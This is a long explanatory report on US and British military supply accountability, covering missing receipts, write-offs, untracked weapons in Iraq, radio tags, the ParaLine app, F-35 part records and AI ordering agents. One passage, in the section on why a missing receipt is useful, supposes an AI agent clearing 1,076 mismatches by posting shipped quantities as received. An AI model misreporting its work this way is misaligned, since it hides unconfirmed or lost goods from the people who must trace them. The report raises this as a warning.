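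*Sustainment of Army Forces in Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Peltz, Halliday and colleagues, 2005), a study for the Army by the research institute RAND, covers the period from the start of the ground war to the fall of Baghdad. It also found too few trucks for dry cargo, but relatively robust supplies of fuel. The 3rd Infantry Division's complaint about fuel is compatible with this, since a theatre can hold plenty of fuel while a battalion far ahead of its tankers runs low. A companion volume by Peltz and others reports that Army warehouses in the field quickly ran down their stocks of parts. Warehouses that had brought their stocks from the United States had a better mix than those that used stocks stored in advance.

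The distribution centre in Kuwait also had too few people. It had about 200 reservists in late February and early March 2003, and did not reach its authorised strength of 965 until May, after the main fighting. It opened with some 5,000 pallets already waiting. The centre was short of people because planners sent combat units first. They had dropped the usual method of scheduling combat and support units together and divided the deployment into more than 50 separate orders. Logistics commanders had to argue for each of their own units, often without success.

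Depots in the United States made the centre's work harder by mixing goods for several units on one pallet. Army officials had expected each pallet to hold goods for a single unit or location, as in peacetime, but the depots were overwhelmed with orders and mixed the goods to ship them faster. More than 9,000 pallets piled up in Kuwait while staff opened and sorted them. RAND researchers cited by GAO found that a box with goods for several customers took an average of 25 to 30 days to travel from a port in the theatre to the supply activity that had ordered it, compared with 5 to 10 days for a box for one customer.

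Units ordering supplies may have added to the pressure on the depots. Lippert testified that high-priority requisitions rose from 40 to 60 percent of his agency's workload. He did not say how many were urgent because of the war and how many came from units that no longer trusted the ordinary priorities, but GAO's evidence of duplicate orders suggests there were some of both.

Poor records also wasted the trucks and people the Army did have. According to a distribution centre log entry from 10 April 2003, at least half of the pallets the centre sent to Doha, a US base in Kuwait, came back because they did not belong there. At Arifjan, another base, 20 to 30 percent came back. The centre had not received updated address codes when units moved, so drivers took pallets to the wrong place and staff handled the same cargo two or three times. In Iraq, 17 containers of meals sat at a supply base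 for more than a week because nobody there knew about them.

Poor tracking records were a serious cause of the shortages, but not the only one. They cannot explain the shortages of batteries, track shoes or armoured Humvees, for which demand had exceeded stocks and production. For goods that had reached Kuwait, the lack of trucks and people probably did more harm during the advance on Baghdad, because supplies that had been located still had to be driven to the troops. GAO's data do not show exactly how much each cause contributed, and GAO could not trace the effect of the mixed pallets on individual items. The tracking problems outlasted the fighting. In the autumn of 2003, months after the centre reached full strength, its staff still had to rearrange about 30 percent of the pallets that arrived.

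The Army later dealt with part of the forecasting problem by updating its war reserve models with figures on what units used in Iraq, according to GAO's follow-up. The Defense Department put the US Transportation Command in charge of improving distribution, and in October 2003 it issued a new policy on radio tags.

### The British operation

British forces lost track of their supplies in the same invasion, according to the National Audit Office's *Operation TELIC* (2003), a review by Britain's public spending auditor. Staff often had to find a container and open it to learn what it held. One division sent a team from Kuwait back to a depot in England to look for chemical-detector supplies, but the team did not find them. Commanders could not locate a shipment of engines and other large assemblies, although the logistics organisation at home had the information, so the military stripped a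 second set from vehicles in Britain and Germany and flew it out as a precaution. Units that doubted their orders would arrive on time reordered at a higher priority. Only 8 percent of the fastest-class requests logged by the main logistics centre in Kuwait were met within the 48-hour target, though most of these requests were not operationally urgent. As in the American case, some shortages had other causes, because Britain had started the war with too few nerve-agent detectors and vehicle spares. But desert clothing, body armour and medical supplies reached the theatre without reaching some of the troops who needed them. Air Chief Marshal Stirrup later told the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public investigation of the war, that in some instances people did not know where in the theatre the equipment was.

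## Shipments and weapons without receipts

The Army's $1.2 billion gap between goods shipped and goods acknowledged as received in 2003 arose in a war zone, where radios failed and units kept moving. The Army had a similar problem with repair contractors in the United States, even though they had fixed addresses and working telephones. It sends these contractors thousands of components a year, from circuit cards to turbine engines. Defense Department rules required confirmation of receipt for every shipment, and in 2005 GAO checked whether the Army had these confirmations.

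### Repair contractors

Under the rules, the contractor enters the arrival in its own property records and notifies the Army's inventory control point, the office that manages the item and keeps the Army's record of it. That office then posts the receipt. If it receives no notice within 45 days of shipment, it must ask the contractor what happened.

GAO searched the fiscal 2004 records of two of the Army's three main inventory control points for receipts that matched each shipment's document number, stock number and quantity. It found matches for 1,457 shipments of unclassified repair items but not for the other 1,076, or 42 percent, which were worth $481.7 million. Of these, 583 had no receipt at all, 302 had receipts for fewer items than the Army had shipped, and 191 had receipts for more.

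GAO then asked the contractors about a random sample of the unmatched shipments. From their answers and its own follow-up, it estimated that about 15 percent of the unmatched shipments could not be confirmed as received:

1,076 shipments × 15% ≈ 161 shipments

GAO estimated their value at about $68 million, with a margin of error from $26.7 million to $109.5 million. Most of the goods had therefore arrived, and the Army's records were at fault. But one unconfirmed shipment held 30 aircraft rotary-wing components worth $8.3 million. Neither the Army nor the contractor had a record of its arrival, and GAO could not determine what happened to it.

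GAO estimated that the contractors had notified the Army of 82 percent of the shipments, but Army regulations didn't specify how they should do so. Some item managers telephoned the contractors, while others relied on routine reports or looked in the contractors' databases. The manager might then pass the confirmation to a colleague, who typed it into the Army's system. Only about a third of contractors had an automatic link. Confirmations could get lost at any of these steps, and a routine check at 45 days would have caught many of the missing ones. GAO had already found that the Air Force's follow-up with its own contractors was ineffective.

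The Army also did not routinely tell contractors what it was sending. Several contractors said they had not reported errors in shipments because they had not expected the shipments. Some learned of a shipment only when GAO's questionnaire arrived.

This made another Army practice risky. The Army recorded no receipts for parts it supplied for contractors' repair work, and assumed the parts had arrived unless the contractor complained. A contractor who doesn't know a box is coming has no reason to complain when it fails to arrive. Still, the assumption was usually right, since contractors could confirm all but about 2 percent of the unclassified shipments.

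In a draft, GAO mistakenly listed one classified shipment as unaccounted for, and it withdrew the finding after the Defense Department objected. The Army had sent broken items to a contractor, which repaired them and shipped them to Fort Bliss, Texas, under the same document number. The Army mistakenly gave GAO the record of the return shipment, so GAO asked the contractor to confirm receiving items that the contractor had sent.

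### From a missing receipt to a purchase

Goods on a shelf do not count as stock on hand until someone posts a receipt. In 2004 the Army Audit Agency found that poor receipt records had caused the Army to understate its balances of some items by about $40.8 million. Goods without a receipt still count toward the inventory position while their due-in, the record of an expected delivery, is open. If someone writes the shipment off, the goods no longer count toward that position, and the software may order replacements.

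The Navy's policy was to treat a shipment as lost if nobody had confirmed its arrival after 6 or 11 months, depending on its value. In 1999 GAO reported that the Navy had written off more than $3 billion of goods in transit over three fiscal years, including guided-missile launchers and night-vision devices.

Navy officials said that many of the goods had arrived, and the evidence largely supports them. GAO's *Department of the Navy* (2000) reports that investigators confirmed the delivery of 58 of 64 shipments that the Navy had been unable to account for in the earlier review. The Navy lacked the papers needed to trace the other six. The investigators found no sign of theft, but they had chosen the shipments partly by location, so the result can't be applied to the whole $3 billion. A Navy team later reported that 8,542 shipments written off in fiscal 1999, worth $143.3 million, had reached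 their intended recipients, according to GAO's *Navy In-Transit Inventory Initiatives*.

Small clerical errors caused many of the write-offs. For 25 shipments, the receiving facility reported the receipt under a different document number from the one the Navy was tracking. In one case the numbers differed by one character, a 1 in place of a 0. The Navy's system continued to list the original number as not received until the Navy wrote the goods off.

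It is harder to show that the write-offs led to needless purchases. The Navy wrote off 67 aircraft generators in 1997, although a repair company in Singapore had received them. In October 1999 it bought 88 generators for $1.2 million and began the purchase of 145 more. Some of that money may have been wasted, but the purchases came two years after the write-off, and the generators in Singapore had gone there for repair, so they could not all have filled an order at once. The Navy also wrote off 11 cockpit video recorders in the same year that it bought 185, so the write-off could explain at most 11 of those purchases. GAO said that only an audit could establish whether the write-offs had caused the purchases.

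### When no receipt ever comes

The Navy also closed some records without declaring a loss or checking that the goods had arrived. It periodically ran a program that posted a "presumptive receipt" for shipments to places that did not have to report arrivals. Eighteen of the shipments GAO traced appeared as losses because the Navy had either failed to run the program or run it without success.

Assuming that a customer had received a shipment could hide a serious error. In its 1999 review, GAO found that the Navy's inventory office had made this assumption about a shipment valued at $606,330 that the depot had never sent.

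The Defense Logistics Agency's current procedure gives the receiving side several chances to object before a supplier closes an order. It applies to military units that receive wholesale stock, and also to contractors that receive government parts and to maintenance facilities that take formal responsibility for the items they repair. If nothing arrives, the deadlines run from the day the shipper released the goods to the carrier:

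| Destination | Recipient reports that nothing came | Supplier asks for an answer | Supplier may close the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental United States | Day 12 | Day 17 | Day 27 |
| Overseas, transport categories 1 and 2 | Day 29 | Day 34 | Day 44 |
| Overseas, transport category 3 | Day 76 | Day 81 | Day 91 |

Besides confirming receipt, the recipient can use one code to report a quantity that has not arrived and another to tell the supplier that the goods are still in transit. The in-transit code keeps the record open and prompts a new inquiry after 45 days. The recipient sends a new acknowledgment if goods arrive after it has reported them missing. If staff cannot identify the document number on a delivery, they post the receipt under a local number and send no acknowledgment, so the supplier may keep asking about goods the recipient already has.

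If the recipient doesn't answer within 30 days of the inquiry, the supplier includes the failure in a management report, which the services use to find unresponsive units. Status code D9 notifies a unit that the supplier closed the order because no acknowledgment came, whereas a presumptive receipt looks like evidence that the goods arrived. A unit that receives D9 can still dispute the bill, report a discrepancy or send the acknowledgment late.

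The department was still changing the acknowledgment message in 2025. DPAS's *Implement ADC 1466 Report Missing PMR Receiving Discrepancy* (2025), a change request filed that June, would let staff add a code when they have a problem recording a receipt, such as a missing advance notice of the delivery. The supplier would see the code in the acknowledgment. The Army's contractors in 2004 could have used such a code to report that nobody had told them what to expect.

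### Weapons for Iraqi forces

The Army had a clear rule for dealing with its repair contractors, but its staff did not follow it consistently. In Iraq, the United States handed out weapons without deciding which rules applied. It had provided about $19.2 billion since 2003 to build up Iraq's army and police. From June 2004, a new headquarters, the Multinational Security Transition Command–Iraq, led much of the training and equipping of these forces.

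GAO's *Stabilizing Iraq* (2007) compares two accounts of the equipment issued to Iraqi forces by September 2005. One is from the headquarters' former commander, and the other is from the headquarters' property books, the spreadsheets in which staff listed what they had issued. All the figures are approximate.

| Item | Commander's figure | Property books | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK-47 rifles | 185,000 | 75,000 | 110,000 |
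| Pistols | 170,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| Body armour | 215,000 | 80,000 | 135,000 |
| Helmets | 140,000 | 25,000 | 115,000 |

The rifles and pistols together make up the 190,000 weapons that the department could not fully trace. These weapons were not necessarily lost or stolen, since GAO could not fully establish whether the commander's figures were accurate, and officials admitted that the property books were incomplete. No one could tell from the records whether an unrecorded rifle was with the police officer it was meant for or with an insurgent who had bought it.

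The headquarters kept no central record until December 2005, about 18 months after it began work. When staff set up the property books, they tried to recover the earlier records. The table includes what they had found by January 2007, when more than half of the rifles the commander had reported still had no entry.

Orders issued in 2004 required coalition forces to record each weapon's serial number, fill in a hand receipt and get an Iraqi official's signature. A hand receipt is an Army form that shows which person or unit is directly responsible for an item. But the orders did not require anyone to gather the records in one place, and they had lapsed by November 2005. Officials could not give GAO the exact date because they had lost the information in a computer failure. New orders in December 2005 covered the police and other Interior Ministry forces, but no comprehensive order covered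 the Iraqi army.

Congress had funded the programme outside the usual channels for military aid, and defence officials disagreed about whether the usual rules applied, including the requirement to register small-arms serial numbers. Former officials also said that they had too few staff, that the distribution network was not fully working until mid-2005, and that they had to equip Iraqi units quickly because those units were already fighting.

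GAO asked for the documents supporting property book entries from four sample weeks in 2006. The headquarters supplied only a few delivery confirmations from before June, and more from after June, when newly arrived officials began to press for them. The sample was too small to represent all the records, but staff across the programme had not consistently collected documents showing the delivery date, the quantity and the receiving unit. An auditor needs the quantity to detect a short delivery and the unit's name to know whom to ask. Without the date, it is hard to tell whether two documents describe the same delivery.

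Collecting the papers was dangerous. Officials could not travel freely in Iraq, so they relied on warehouse staff to send copies by scanner, fax or computer. Other staff then typed the details into spreadsheets. The spreadsheet for the Iraqi defence ministry had 227 columns and 5,342 rows, or more than 1.2 million cells. Staff found numerous typing mistakes and had to correct them from the original papers, but they could not check entries that had no paper behind them.

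### What a signature proves

A complete receipt shows that a named person accepted a stated quantity at a particular place and time. If the goods later disappear, an investigator knows where to start. The receipt is weaker evidence of what was in the boxes.

Suppose a truck delivers five sealed crates, each labelled as holding ten rifles. The storekeeper signs for 50 without opening them. If one crate holds only eight, the receipt is wrong but matches the shipping papers. It would also match if the storekeeper copied the figure from the shipping notice without counting the crates, or signed on Thursday for a delivery that came on Monday. Requiring serial numbers makes it harder to sign without checking, because the storekeeper normally has to open a crate to read them. But if the packing list gives the serial numbers, the storekeeper can copy those too.

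Of the Army's 1,076 unmatched shipments to contractors, 493 had receipts for a different quantity than was shipped. Some of these mismatches were probably typing errors or incomplete deliveries, but others may have come from people who had counted the items they received. If every contractor had copied the shipping figure, all 493 would have matched, and nobody would have known whether the goods were there.

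A signature also does not show what happened to the goods afterwards. Staff at a depot in San Diego signed for nine of the Navy shipments that GAO traced, some of which contained classified missile launchers. The depot could not show that it had stored the goods properly or reported their arrival to the Navy's inventory office. Current Defense Logistics Agency rules also require a receipt once goods are in government custody at their final destination, even if nobody has yet formally accepted them as what the government ordered.

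A message about a shipment is even weaker evidence. When Navy officials first argued that their missing goods had arrived, they relied mainly on phone calls and emails between the shippers and the intended recipients. GAO found that these mostly concerned shipping and did not prove delivery or receipt.

### Why a missing receipt is useful

GAO learned about the missing rotary-wing components because the Army had no receipt for them. For unclassified repair items, GAO surveyed contractors only about shipments without a matching receipt. If someone had posted a false receipt for all 30 components, the shipment would have been counted among the 1,457 with matching receipts, and GAO would not have asked about it. The survey therefore can't show how many of those 1,457 shipments had false receipts.

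An AI agent could have cleared all 1,076 mismatches by posting the shipped quantity for each one. Most of the entries would have been correct, and the Army's records would have shown no mismatches. But the Army would have lost its list of the roughly 161 shipments that nobody could confirm, which was its best reason to look for them.

An open record helps only if someone follows it up, and in the 1990s there were far too many open records. GAO's *Department of Defense In Transit Inventory* counted about 21 million shipments in fiscal 1997, of which 12.4 million had no notification of receipt and had been outstanding for an average of 145 days. In a sample of 191 shipments of sensitive military property that disposal offices had reported as not received, GAO found that nobody had investigated any of them.

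Staff who know that most missing receipts are clerical errors have little reason to investigate each one. Better record matching can shorten the list of missing receipts. After GAO reviewed the disposal shipments, the department revised its tracking system's rules for comparing records. GAO said the change would eliminate $2.7 billion in erroneous transactions.

The Navy first investigated its most expensive shipments, those worth more than $700,000 that had gone unconfirmed for over 45 days. By September 1999 it had resolved more than 100 of them, worth over $136 million. It then set aside $1.7 million to pay for more staff for a year to work through less expensive shipments. For classified goods, it made the commanding officer of the last traceable holder responsible for either proving that the goods had been shipped or received, or opening a formal investigation.

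## Radio tags, scanners and electronic part records since 2003

In 2003, the staff receiving shipments in Kuwait had very little time to record them. That October, while the staff were still re-sorting mixed pallets, the Defense Department announced a policy to automate some of the recording. Suppliers would attach radio tags to the goods they sold to the military, and readers at depot doors and on conveyors would log the goods as they passed.

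### The tagging policy

The department had used active tags, which have batteries and work over long distances, since the early 1990s. They cost about $100 each, so shippers used them on containers and major items. The new policy added passive tags, which cost between 20 cents and several dollars and could go on a single case. Passive tags run on the reader's power, so their signal is weak and the reader usually has to be within 3 to 10 feet. The department hoped active tags would show where a container was and passive tags would show what was in it without anyone opening it.

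GAO reviewed the radio-tag plan in 2005. The final policy, issued in July 2004, started with four classes of supply at two depots, in California and Pennsylvania, in January 2005. It added six classes and 32 locations a year later. From January 2007, suppliers were to tag shipments to all locations, except bulk goods such as sand and liquids.

The military had little equipment for reading those tags. In January 2005 the services and agencies reported 71 readers and 12 handheld ones, and the Army had none. The services and agencies expected to spend about $437 million on passive tagging between 2006 and 2011, but that total excluded the Air Force and the Marine Corps, which gave no estimates. It also excluded the cost of connecting the readers to the supply systems, which officials thought would be the most expensive part. Without that connection, a reader can detect a pallet at the door while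 the due-in stays open in the supply record. The Navy and Army projected full use in 2016 or later.

The services also doubted that the tags would pay for themselves. The Air Force complained that the department had told it to invest before anyone had documented the savings. A 2004 study for the Navy recommended waiting until the technology was more mature, because no hard data on benefits existed. The department's own analysis estimated savings of between $70 million and $1.781 billion. The department called this case compelling and told the services to go ahead.

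Early trials of radio tags gave mixed results. At a Navy ocean terminal in Norfolk, Virginia, staff stopped using handheld scanners within months and documented shipments by moving them past readers. In another trial, 29 pallets of protective suits travelled from the supplier through a depot to an Army customer. The trial's report called the tags and readers immature. It also found that the depots had not properly documented their receiving procedures, which makes them hard to automate.

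### What a scan or sensor records

A tag read shows which reader detected which tag, and when. The description of the goods comes from data that someone linked to the tag earlier, usually when packing the box. If a packer puts an alternator's tag on a box of filters, every reader between the depot and the motor pool will report an alternator.

Other devices record different events, and each can mislead in its own way.

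| Method | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode scan | Someone pointed a scanner at this label at this time | The label is on the wrong box, or the person scanned a loose label or the same box twice |
| Active tag | This tag was within range of this reader | The battery is dead, or someone has removed goods since the tag's contents list was written |
| Passive tags read in bulk | These tags were close to the reader | The reader misses some tags, or picks up a pallet that is only parked nearby |
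| Satellite tracker | The tracker was at this position when it last reported | Someone has moved the cargo to another container, or the map shows an old position as current |
| Door sensor | Someone opened or closed the door | The sensor cannot show what came out, and a routine inspection also triggers it |
| Weight sensor | The bin or container weighs this much | A different item of similar weight gives the same reading |

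A weight sensor comes closest to measuring the stock itself. If each alternator weighs 6 kilograms and the scale under the bin reads 30 kilograms, the software reports five alternators. But if a mechanic takes a new alternator and leaves the broken one in its place, the weight and the reported count stay the same.

A tracking record can also show an out-of-date location. A container that passed a reader at a port on Monday may be on a truck by Wednesday, but its location field can show the port until another reader detects it. A clerk or AI agent who sees the location without the time of the reading may send someone to the port to collect the container.

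Checking a shipment by two methods is better than using one if the methods can fail for different reasons. A barcode and a passive radio tag often can't, because the tag is usually inside the printed shipping label. Scans of both can match even when the box holds the wrong part. Weighing the box might expose the mistake. Opening it takes longer, but it is the only one of these checks in which someone sees the part.

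### How many tags the readers missed

Officials gave GAO figures from 2004 and early 2005 on the share of tags that readers detected. Some military and commercial users reported detecting about 90 percent of tags on individual cases and pallets. Rates were lower for items on fully loaded pallets, where a Navy test detected 85 percent of the tagged items and Wal-Mart, which was introducing the same technology in its stores, detected 66 percent. The Air Force reported rates of 32 to 65 percent. GAO did not verify the figures, and the trials probably differed in what they tagged and how they packed it, so the figures don't show that the Navy had better equipment than the Air Force.

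The Navy found that metal, liquids and very dense goods interfered with tag readings, which is a problem because it ships engine parts and batteries. Readers also had more trouble with items in the middle of a pallet than with those on the outside. Some tags never worked. A survey of tag makers found that up to 30 percent of chips were damaged when manufacturers attached the antenna, and a further 10 to 15 percent during printing.

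Army officials in charge of buying the equipment thought 90 percent was not good enough for use across the Army. A made-up pallet of 40 cases shows why. On average the reader detects 36 of them and misses four. If each case has a separate 90 percent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting the whole pallet is:

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

So almost every complete pallet would look incomplete. Driving a pallet past the tag reader again would help if the misses were random, but the reader will probably miss a case surrounded by metal parts the second time too.

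When a reader detects tags for only 36 of the 40 cases listed on a shipping notice, the depot has to decide how to record the other four. If its software posts a receipt for 36, staff will spend much of their time looking for cases that are on the pallet. If it posts all 40 because most of the tags match the notice, staff avoid that search, but any sign that a thief has taken a case is lost. The software then records the stolen case as received, even though the reader worked normally and nobody lied.

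The military also needed permission to use the radio frequencies overseas. Army officials said the military did not use radio tags in countries that refused, so a shipment's tag readings could stop at a border for a reason unrelated to the cargo.

### From the 2007 deadline to 2026

GAO recommended a plan for dealing with these problems. The department replied that they had basically been resolved, and GAO disagreed.

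It was hard to tell who was right because the Defense Department was not measuring the results. GAO's *DOD's High-Risk Areas* (2007) counted 478 recommendations that auditors had made about military supply between October 2001 and September 2006. The department had carried out 275 of them, but GAO could not tell how much supply had improved. For example, the department tracked how long customers waited for their orders, but a war can lengthen the wait even if every radio tag works.

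Two years after the deadline for tagging everything, passive tags were in use at only a few sites. In January 2009 GAO reported that the department collected no data on the cost or results of introducing them at those sites. The services decided where to use the technology, and without such data they had little reason to pay for more of it. GAO found that the department also lacked this data for item unique identification, a separate programme that marks each item with a permanent code so that staff can track it throughout its life.

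In 2026 the Army was still discussing passive tags for its own warehouses, known as supply support activities. Rich Martin, who manages supply chains at Army Materiel Command, told a conference in March that the tags could provide a real-time inventory and replace the long counts in which staff check everything in the building (Grant, 2026, *Army previews apps that put supply chain power into Soldier's hands*). The Army would first have to change some of its policies and the way its suppliers package orders. The 2004 policy had already told suppliers to tag their shipments, but 19 years after its last deadline the Army's warehouses still could not count their stock this way.

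Radio tags seem to have improved. *Putting the Foxhole on the Factory Floor* (Adedeji, 2026), by an Army logistics officer who supports wider use of the technology, describes recent trials that tagged individual items. At the West Point uniform factory, fixed readers counted 99 garments in two seconds, and the factory saved 274 hours of labour a year. Defense Logistics Agency trials cut inventory time by 70 percent and reached 98 percent accuracy, with tags that cost close to five cents each.

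These results are encouraging, but Adedeji does not explain how accuracy was measured. If 98 percent is the share of tags that the readers detected, each count of a warehouse with 5,000 tagged items would still miss about 100 of them. Uniforms are also an easy test, because cloth interferes with radio signals much less than metal does. A warehouse full of alternators would better show what the Army could expect. Adedeji wants the department to require tags on selected items and update its labelling standards, so the change would also depend on suppliers.

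### ParaLine

The Army has moved faster with a simpler method, in which soldiers scan equipment in person. ParaLine is an app for the inventories that units carry out when a commander leaves or a regular check of weapons and other property is due. Supply staff used to print lists, count each item by hand and retype the results into the Army's systems.

A soldier using the ParaLine app scans a barcode to verify the serial number, updates the count and signs on a tablet. The app sends the result to the company's supply sergeant and updates the hand receipt in GCSS-Army, along with the records of people further down who have signed for parts of the equipment. Soldiers can work offline for hours and upload their results later, although someone may have moved the equipment by then.

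Army Materiel Command expected in March 2026 to launch the ParaLine app across the Army in early summer, and appears to have done so, perhaps slightly late. By 6 August soldiers could use it on approved government tablets and laptops, according to Grant (2026) in *ParaLine to transform property accountability, give time back to Soldiers*. The command described the rollout as under way but did not say how many of the Army's more than 5,000 supply rooms were using the app. Units need approval from the Army's network command before they can scan with a tablet's camera.

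Some units in the trials cut their inventory time by 80 percent. The Army has given two accounts of the best-known example, which comes from a medical unit at Fort Stewart, Georgia. In March, Martin said the app had cut an inventory from weeks to a few days. In August, Captain Hannah Jones, who had commanded a company of the 14th Field Hospital there, said her unit had finished in under three hours. They were probably describing the same inventory.

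Neither account shows whether the records became more accurate. Jones told Grant that the app had eliminated discrepancies. This is plausible because nobody had to copy serial numbers by hand, but discrepancies would also disappear if soldiers accepted the number already on the screen without checking it against the equipment. To find out how often that happens, the Army would need a second team to recount some of the equipment without seeing the first team's results.

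Much of ParaLine's value as evidence comes from the soldier, who has to stand near the equipment and sign for what is there. With a passive reader, the soldier would not have to walk to the equipment, but nobody would notice if a generator with a working tag had lost its engine. Martin said in March that the app scanned item unique identification tags, but the August announcement lists the use of those codes to resolve discrepancies as a future feature, along with passive radio tags. These are the two functions most relevant to tracking goods.

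Federal News Network's *Army tries to solve supply chain management problems with mobile apps* describes a similar, earlier Army plan to replace handheld scanners, which cost about $2,000 each, with mobile apps. The apps were to send data to the Army's previous property system and to the department's register of item codes.

### Why scanned stock records are still wrong

Shops have scanned their goods for decades, but their stock records are often wrong. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, compared nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one large retailer with physical counts. About 65 percent of the records did not match, including those off by a single item. The figure comes from one company and can't be applied to an Army warehouse, but it is a reason not to treat scanned records as physical counts.

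Stock records can be wrong even when the scanner works perfectly. Suppose a customer buys one tin of tomato soup and one of chicken soup at the same price, and the cashier scans the tomato soup twice. The customer pays the right amount, but the shop now has one more tin of tomato soup than its records show and one fewer of chicken. A storekeeper who hands out two similar oil filters and scans one of them twice makes the same mistake. Theft and breakage also change the stock without a scan.

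Some of these errors correct themselves when the shelf runs out and someone complains, but others can last for months. Suppose a warehouse reorders alternators when its inventory position falls to two. Its records show three on hand, but the shelf is empty:

3 on hand + 0 due in − 0 owed to customers = 3

The position would normally fall as the warehouse issued more alternators, but the warehouse has none to issue. Unless someone records the failed request as an unfilled order or counts the shelf, the position stays at three and the software orders no replacements. A false receipt can block replacements in the same way.

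### The F-35's electronic part records

For some parts, a mechanic needs to know how much life is left as well as where to find them. Suppose a pump can safely run for 2,000 flight hours and has already run for 1,400 in another aircraft. It has 600 hours left, but a mechanic can't tell that by looking at it. On the F-35 fighter, certain parts therefore come with an electronic record of their history and remaining life.

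GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes how squadrons used electronic part records in the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which handled the F-35's maintenance, supplies and mission planning. To be cleared for flight, an aircraft had to be electronically "complete", with every required record for its installed parts in the system. If a record was missing, ALIS signalled that the aircraft should stay on the ground.

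#### Parts without records

Many parts arrived without their records. The contract required Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, to deliver parts that were ready to install, with their electronic logs. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of F-35 Ready-For-Issue Spare Parts and Sustainment Performance Incentive Fees* (2019), by the Defense Department's internal watchdog, examined whether the department had received such parts. At one location, 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered in June 2018 had no electronic record:

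213 ÷ 263 ≈ 81%

The affected parts included wheel, seat and window assemblies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Government staff spent many hours making up for the missing logs, and the Inspector General wanted the company to repay the cost. The audit also warned that until the department solved the problem, it would keep paying up to $55 million a year for parts that were not ready to install, according to WTKR (2019), a Virginia television station.

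The department had also paid Lockheed Martin performance bonuses based on what the Inspector General called "inflated and unverified" hours of aircraft availability. Workarounds by squadron staff can hide incomplete deliveries, because a jet counts as available if mechanics keep it flying by tracking a part's hours by hand.

#### Grounded aircraft and ignored warnings

GAO visited five of the ten US F-35 locations, and users at all five said electronic records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. During six months of 2019, one location had between zero and 400 such problems a week. Mechanics often knew that a part was safe and correctly installed, but ALIS still signalled that the aircraft should not fly.

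Squadrons could wait for the contractor to fix the record, which sometimes took months. One location reported that unresolved requests, mainly about part records, had grounded its aircraft for 9,262 hours in a year, or 9 percent of possible flight hours. If those are clock hours, they equal one jet sitting idle for about 386 days. Another location lost 2,200 hours in six months. Staff couldn't search for solutions other squadrons had already received, so they had to submit a new request each time, and the department paid a fee for each one.

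Squadron leaders could also decide to fly anyway. At one location they commonly released aircraft with more than 20 missing or inaccurate records that should have grounded them. Users worried that people who ignored false warnings every day would eventually ignore a real one. One commander usually had his mechanics fix the data problems before a flight, but said that in wartime his squadron would fly without the data and accept the risk.

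Many staff stopped trusting ALIS and kept their own spreadsheets of inspection deadlines and aircraft performance. Users at one location estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three to five full-time people. The spreadsheets could also contain mistakes, which might lead a mechanic to overlook something important.

These figures came from individual locations, and the department had not worked out how ALIS affected the whole fleet's readiness. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal 2021 and 44 percent in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials attributed the drop in 2025 to scarce parts, corrosion work and new aircraft that arrived unable to fly missions because their software was late, so the decline should not be blamed on missing electronic records.

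#### The missing parts list

The department doesn't know how many F-35 parts it owns or where they all are. The countries that fly the aircraft share a pool of spares that the department owns and the main contractors manage. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the pool is spread across more than 50 sites belonging to other companies and organisations. An electronic record can track a part from one aircraft to another, but it can't show that the list of parts is complete.

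The F-35 programme office has been trying to build that list. GAO found that through fiscal 2025 the office counted only equipment worth more than $1 million and did not verify all the data in the property records. Its fiscal 2026 counts relied on data that contractors gave officials during site visits. Officials could confirm the listed parts by looking for them on the contractors' shelves, but to find unlisted parts they would also have to check what is on the shelves against the list.

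The programme office plans to spend an additional $7.3 billion on spare parts and repair materials by 2031. GAO warned that without an accurate list, the office could buy parts it already has.

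## Experiments with AI agents that order stock and wait for it

When a delivery is late, someone has to decide whether to keep waiting or order again. Units in the Gulf often ordered again, adding duplicates to an overloaded system, while the Navy wrote off goods that had arrived. Since 2025, researchers have given this decision to AI agents, mostly in simulated shops. The shops sell trousers and soft drinks, but the agents use the same kinds of records as a warehouse: the stock on the shelf, the quantity on order and the expected delivery date.

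### How one lost order affects the next

The inventory position includes goods still due in, so the ordering formula goes wrong when a delivery disappears and nobody removes it from the records.

Suppose a warehouse wants an inventory position of 100 alternators. It has 60 on the shelf, so the software orders 40, and those 40 never arrive. The warehouse then issues 30 alternators to mechanics, and the software orders again:

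| Step | On the shelf | Recorded as due in | Inventory position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Software orders 40, which go missing | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Warehouse issues 30 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Software orders 30 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| The 30 arrive | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The position is back at 100, so the software orders nothing more, although the shelf holds only 60. Filling the shelf after the mechanics took their 30 would have required an order of 70. Every later order will also be 40 too small to fill the shelf until someone writes off the missing delivery. The shortage doesn't grow, because the software still replaces whatever the warehouse issues. Staff at a warehouse that rarely needs more than 60 alternators between deliveries might not notice the shortage for a long time.

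Further losses make the shortage worse. If one order in four disappears, the warehouse will have lost about 100 alternators, the whole target, by the time it has ordered about 400. The position will then stay at 100 with nothing on the shelf, and the software will never order again.

### InventoryBench

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested how well language models cope with lost orders. They built InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems, each covering one product over about 50 periods. They generated the demand for 720 of the problems, using patterns such as a sudden doubling or a slow decline. The other 600 use a year of weekly sales of 200 products from the clothing retailer H&M.

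The problems have three delivery settings: orders arrive immediately, after exactly four periods, or unpredictably. In the unpredictable setting, each order is equally likely to arrive after one, two or three periods or never. The standard formula sets a target from past demand and the promised delivery time, subtracts the inventory position and limits the size of each order. It cannot detect a lost order, so it counts the missing goods as in transit until the simulation ends.

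Baek and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the order: the formula alone, the formula using a model's estimates of demand and delivery time, the model alone, and the model after seeing the formula's recommendation. The score is the profit earned divided by the profit from meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock, so a score of 1 is out of reach in practice. Any overall loss counts as zero. The table gives the average scores for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had the best overall result of the three models tested.

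| How the order is chosen | All 1,320 problems | 440 problems with unpredictable deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Formula using the model's estimates | 0.501 | 0.218 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
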